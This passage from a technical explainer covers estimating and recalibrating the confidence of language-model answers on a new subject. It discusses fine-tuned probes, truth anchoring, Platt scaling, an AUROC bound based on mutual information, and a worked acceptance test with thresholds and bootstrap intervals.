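| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 21% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Ranking improved for all three models, but calibration got slightly worse for two of them. Llama 2 solved only two of the 62 problems, so its AUROC of 0.80 means very little. Mistral's AUROC of 0.85 is based on 17 correct solutions and has a standard error of about 0.06.

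The fine-tuned models partly learn which questions are hard. To test this, the team kept each training question and its grade but replaced the model's answer with an incorrect option, so that only the question could predict the grade. Models trained this way did about as well as a frozen probe, but clearly worse than models trained on the real answers. Training on the real answers therefore also teaches a model to use the relation between question and answer, which makes it more promising for subjects with a different mix of easy and hard questions.

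The sampling baseline used the probability of the group of samples that agreed with the model's answer, rather than semantic entropy, and the researchers didn't tune its sampling settings. The study therefore doesn't settle whether fine-tuning beats semantic entropy on a new subject.

Liu and colleagues found partial support for this in a different set-up. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 on their 41 datasets and got 77.7% accuracy on the new tasks, compared with 70.5% for their better probe. But with only one training task, fine-tuning did worse than the probe. Letting the features change seems to help only when the training data are varied enough to keep the model from learning one dataset's peculiarities.

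Fine-tuning takes more computation than training a probe. Each fine-tuning run used about one to three GPU-days (a GPU-day is one GPU running for a day). The operator also has to switch between the original weights for answering and the fine-tuned weights for scoring.

### Recalibrating on the new subject

If a probe still ranks answers well on a new subject, a small sample of graded answers can correct its probabilities. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this step truth anchoring. They use graded answers to train a small neural network that converts a single raw score into a probability that the answer is correct. They tested the method on ten existing scores, including entropy, P(True) and semantic entropy.

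The table gives the ECE of Ministral 3 (8 billion parameters), averaged over the ten scores, with the correction fitted on each of three datasets.

| Correction fitted on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

A correction fitted on another dataset always helped on average, but one fitted on questions from the test dataset was always better. The uncorrected figures look especially bad because several of the scores, such as entropy, were not designed as probabilities.

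Unlike temperature scaling, the network can also change the order of the answers, which helps when a score ranks them backwards. For a Gemma model on PopQA, it raised the AUROC of one score based on changes between layers from 0.18 to 0.82. But with only eight labels from TriviaQA, the correction lowered the average AUROC by 0.07, since a flexible curve can fit noise in such a small sample. With 100 labels, Platt scaling is probably the safer choice.

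Suppose a probe trained on trivia scores 100 graded law answers, and for simplicity gives only three different scores.

| Probe score | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.76, but only 40% of the answers are correct. Subtracting 1.96 from every score's log-odds lowers the average to 0.40 and produces the last column. With one bin per score, the ECE falls from 0.36 to 0.03, though this overstates the improvement because the correction was fitted to the same answers. The AUROC stays at 0.76.

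The operator can also reset the threshold. The old threshold of 0.80 lets through 70 answers, of which 53% are correct. Raising it to 0.95 lets through 30, of which 70% are correct. The 70% figure is uncertain, because 21 correct out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 52% to 83%.

Now suppose that 12 of the 30 answers scored 0.95 are correct, along with 16 of the 40 scored 0.80 and 12 of the 30 scored 0.50. Every group is then 40% correct, and the AUROC is 0.5. The best correction gives every answer a score of 0.40, which brings the ECE to 0. But no threshold can raise accuracy above 40%, because the scores contain no information about which answers are right.

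Srey, Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If a is the share of correct answers and I is the mutual information between score and correctness, a measure in nats of how much one reveals about the other, then

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √(I ÷ (2 × a × (1 − a)))

With a = 0.5 and I = 0.01, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.64. Transforming the score cannot increase I, so a better ranking requires another source of information. For example, in the paper's results, the AUROC of P(True) for the Gemma model on SciQ stayed at 0.48 while its ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.03.

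### An acceptance test for a new subject

An operator can find out which situation applies before relying on the probe:

1. Draw about 400 questions at random from those users ask in the new subject, and have the model answer them with its usual prompt and settings.
2. Grade the answers, and have a person check a sample of the grades.
3. Compute the probe's AUROC on these answers alone.
4. Compute the AUROC of mean token entropy on the same answers, and of semantic entropy if the budget allows extra samples.
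5. Use a paired bootstrap to get a 95% interval for the difference between the probe and the better entropy score.

The questions should cover only the new subject. Pooling can inflate a probe's AUROC even within one benchmark. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.894 when they pooled answers from six language models, but an average of 0.857 when they scored each model's answers separately.

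A sample of 100 answers is enough to detect a score that performs very badly, but not to choose between two reasonable ones. In the law example, the AUROC of 0.76 has a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.86. If the model is rarely wrong, even 400 answers may be too few.

Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.74 and entropy has 0.66, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.14. The whole interval is above zero, which justifies using the probe. The operator can then fit the Platt correction and choose a threshold on half of the graded answers, and check accuracy and coverage on the other half.

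Keeping the old threshold would be risky even after a good result. In the study by Rathmayr and colleagues, the F1 for flagging unsupported answers at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.76 overall, where 35% of answers were unsupported, but only about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where about 10% were. The AUROC for both was still above 0.80. Some of the drop in F1 comes from the lower share of unsupported answers. A detector that catches 75% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 12% of the others has an F1 of 0.76 when 35% of answers are unsupported and 0.53 when 10% are.

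If the interval for the difference includes zero, the test has not shown that the probe adds anything, and entropy is the simpler choice. The operator could also try combining the two, since they may miss different errors. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues found that fitting the correction to two scores together could improve ranking, particularly when the scores came from different kinds of information. The combination has to pass the same test on answers not used to fit it.

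A probe that does clearly worse than entropy should be rejected for that subject, however well it did on its own. If entropy also scores close to 0.5, resetting entropy's threshold will not help, and the system needs another way to check those answers, such as a search or a human expert.
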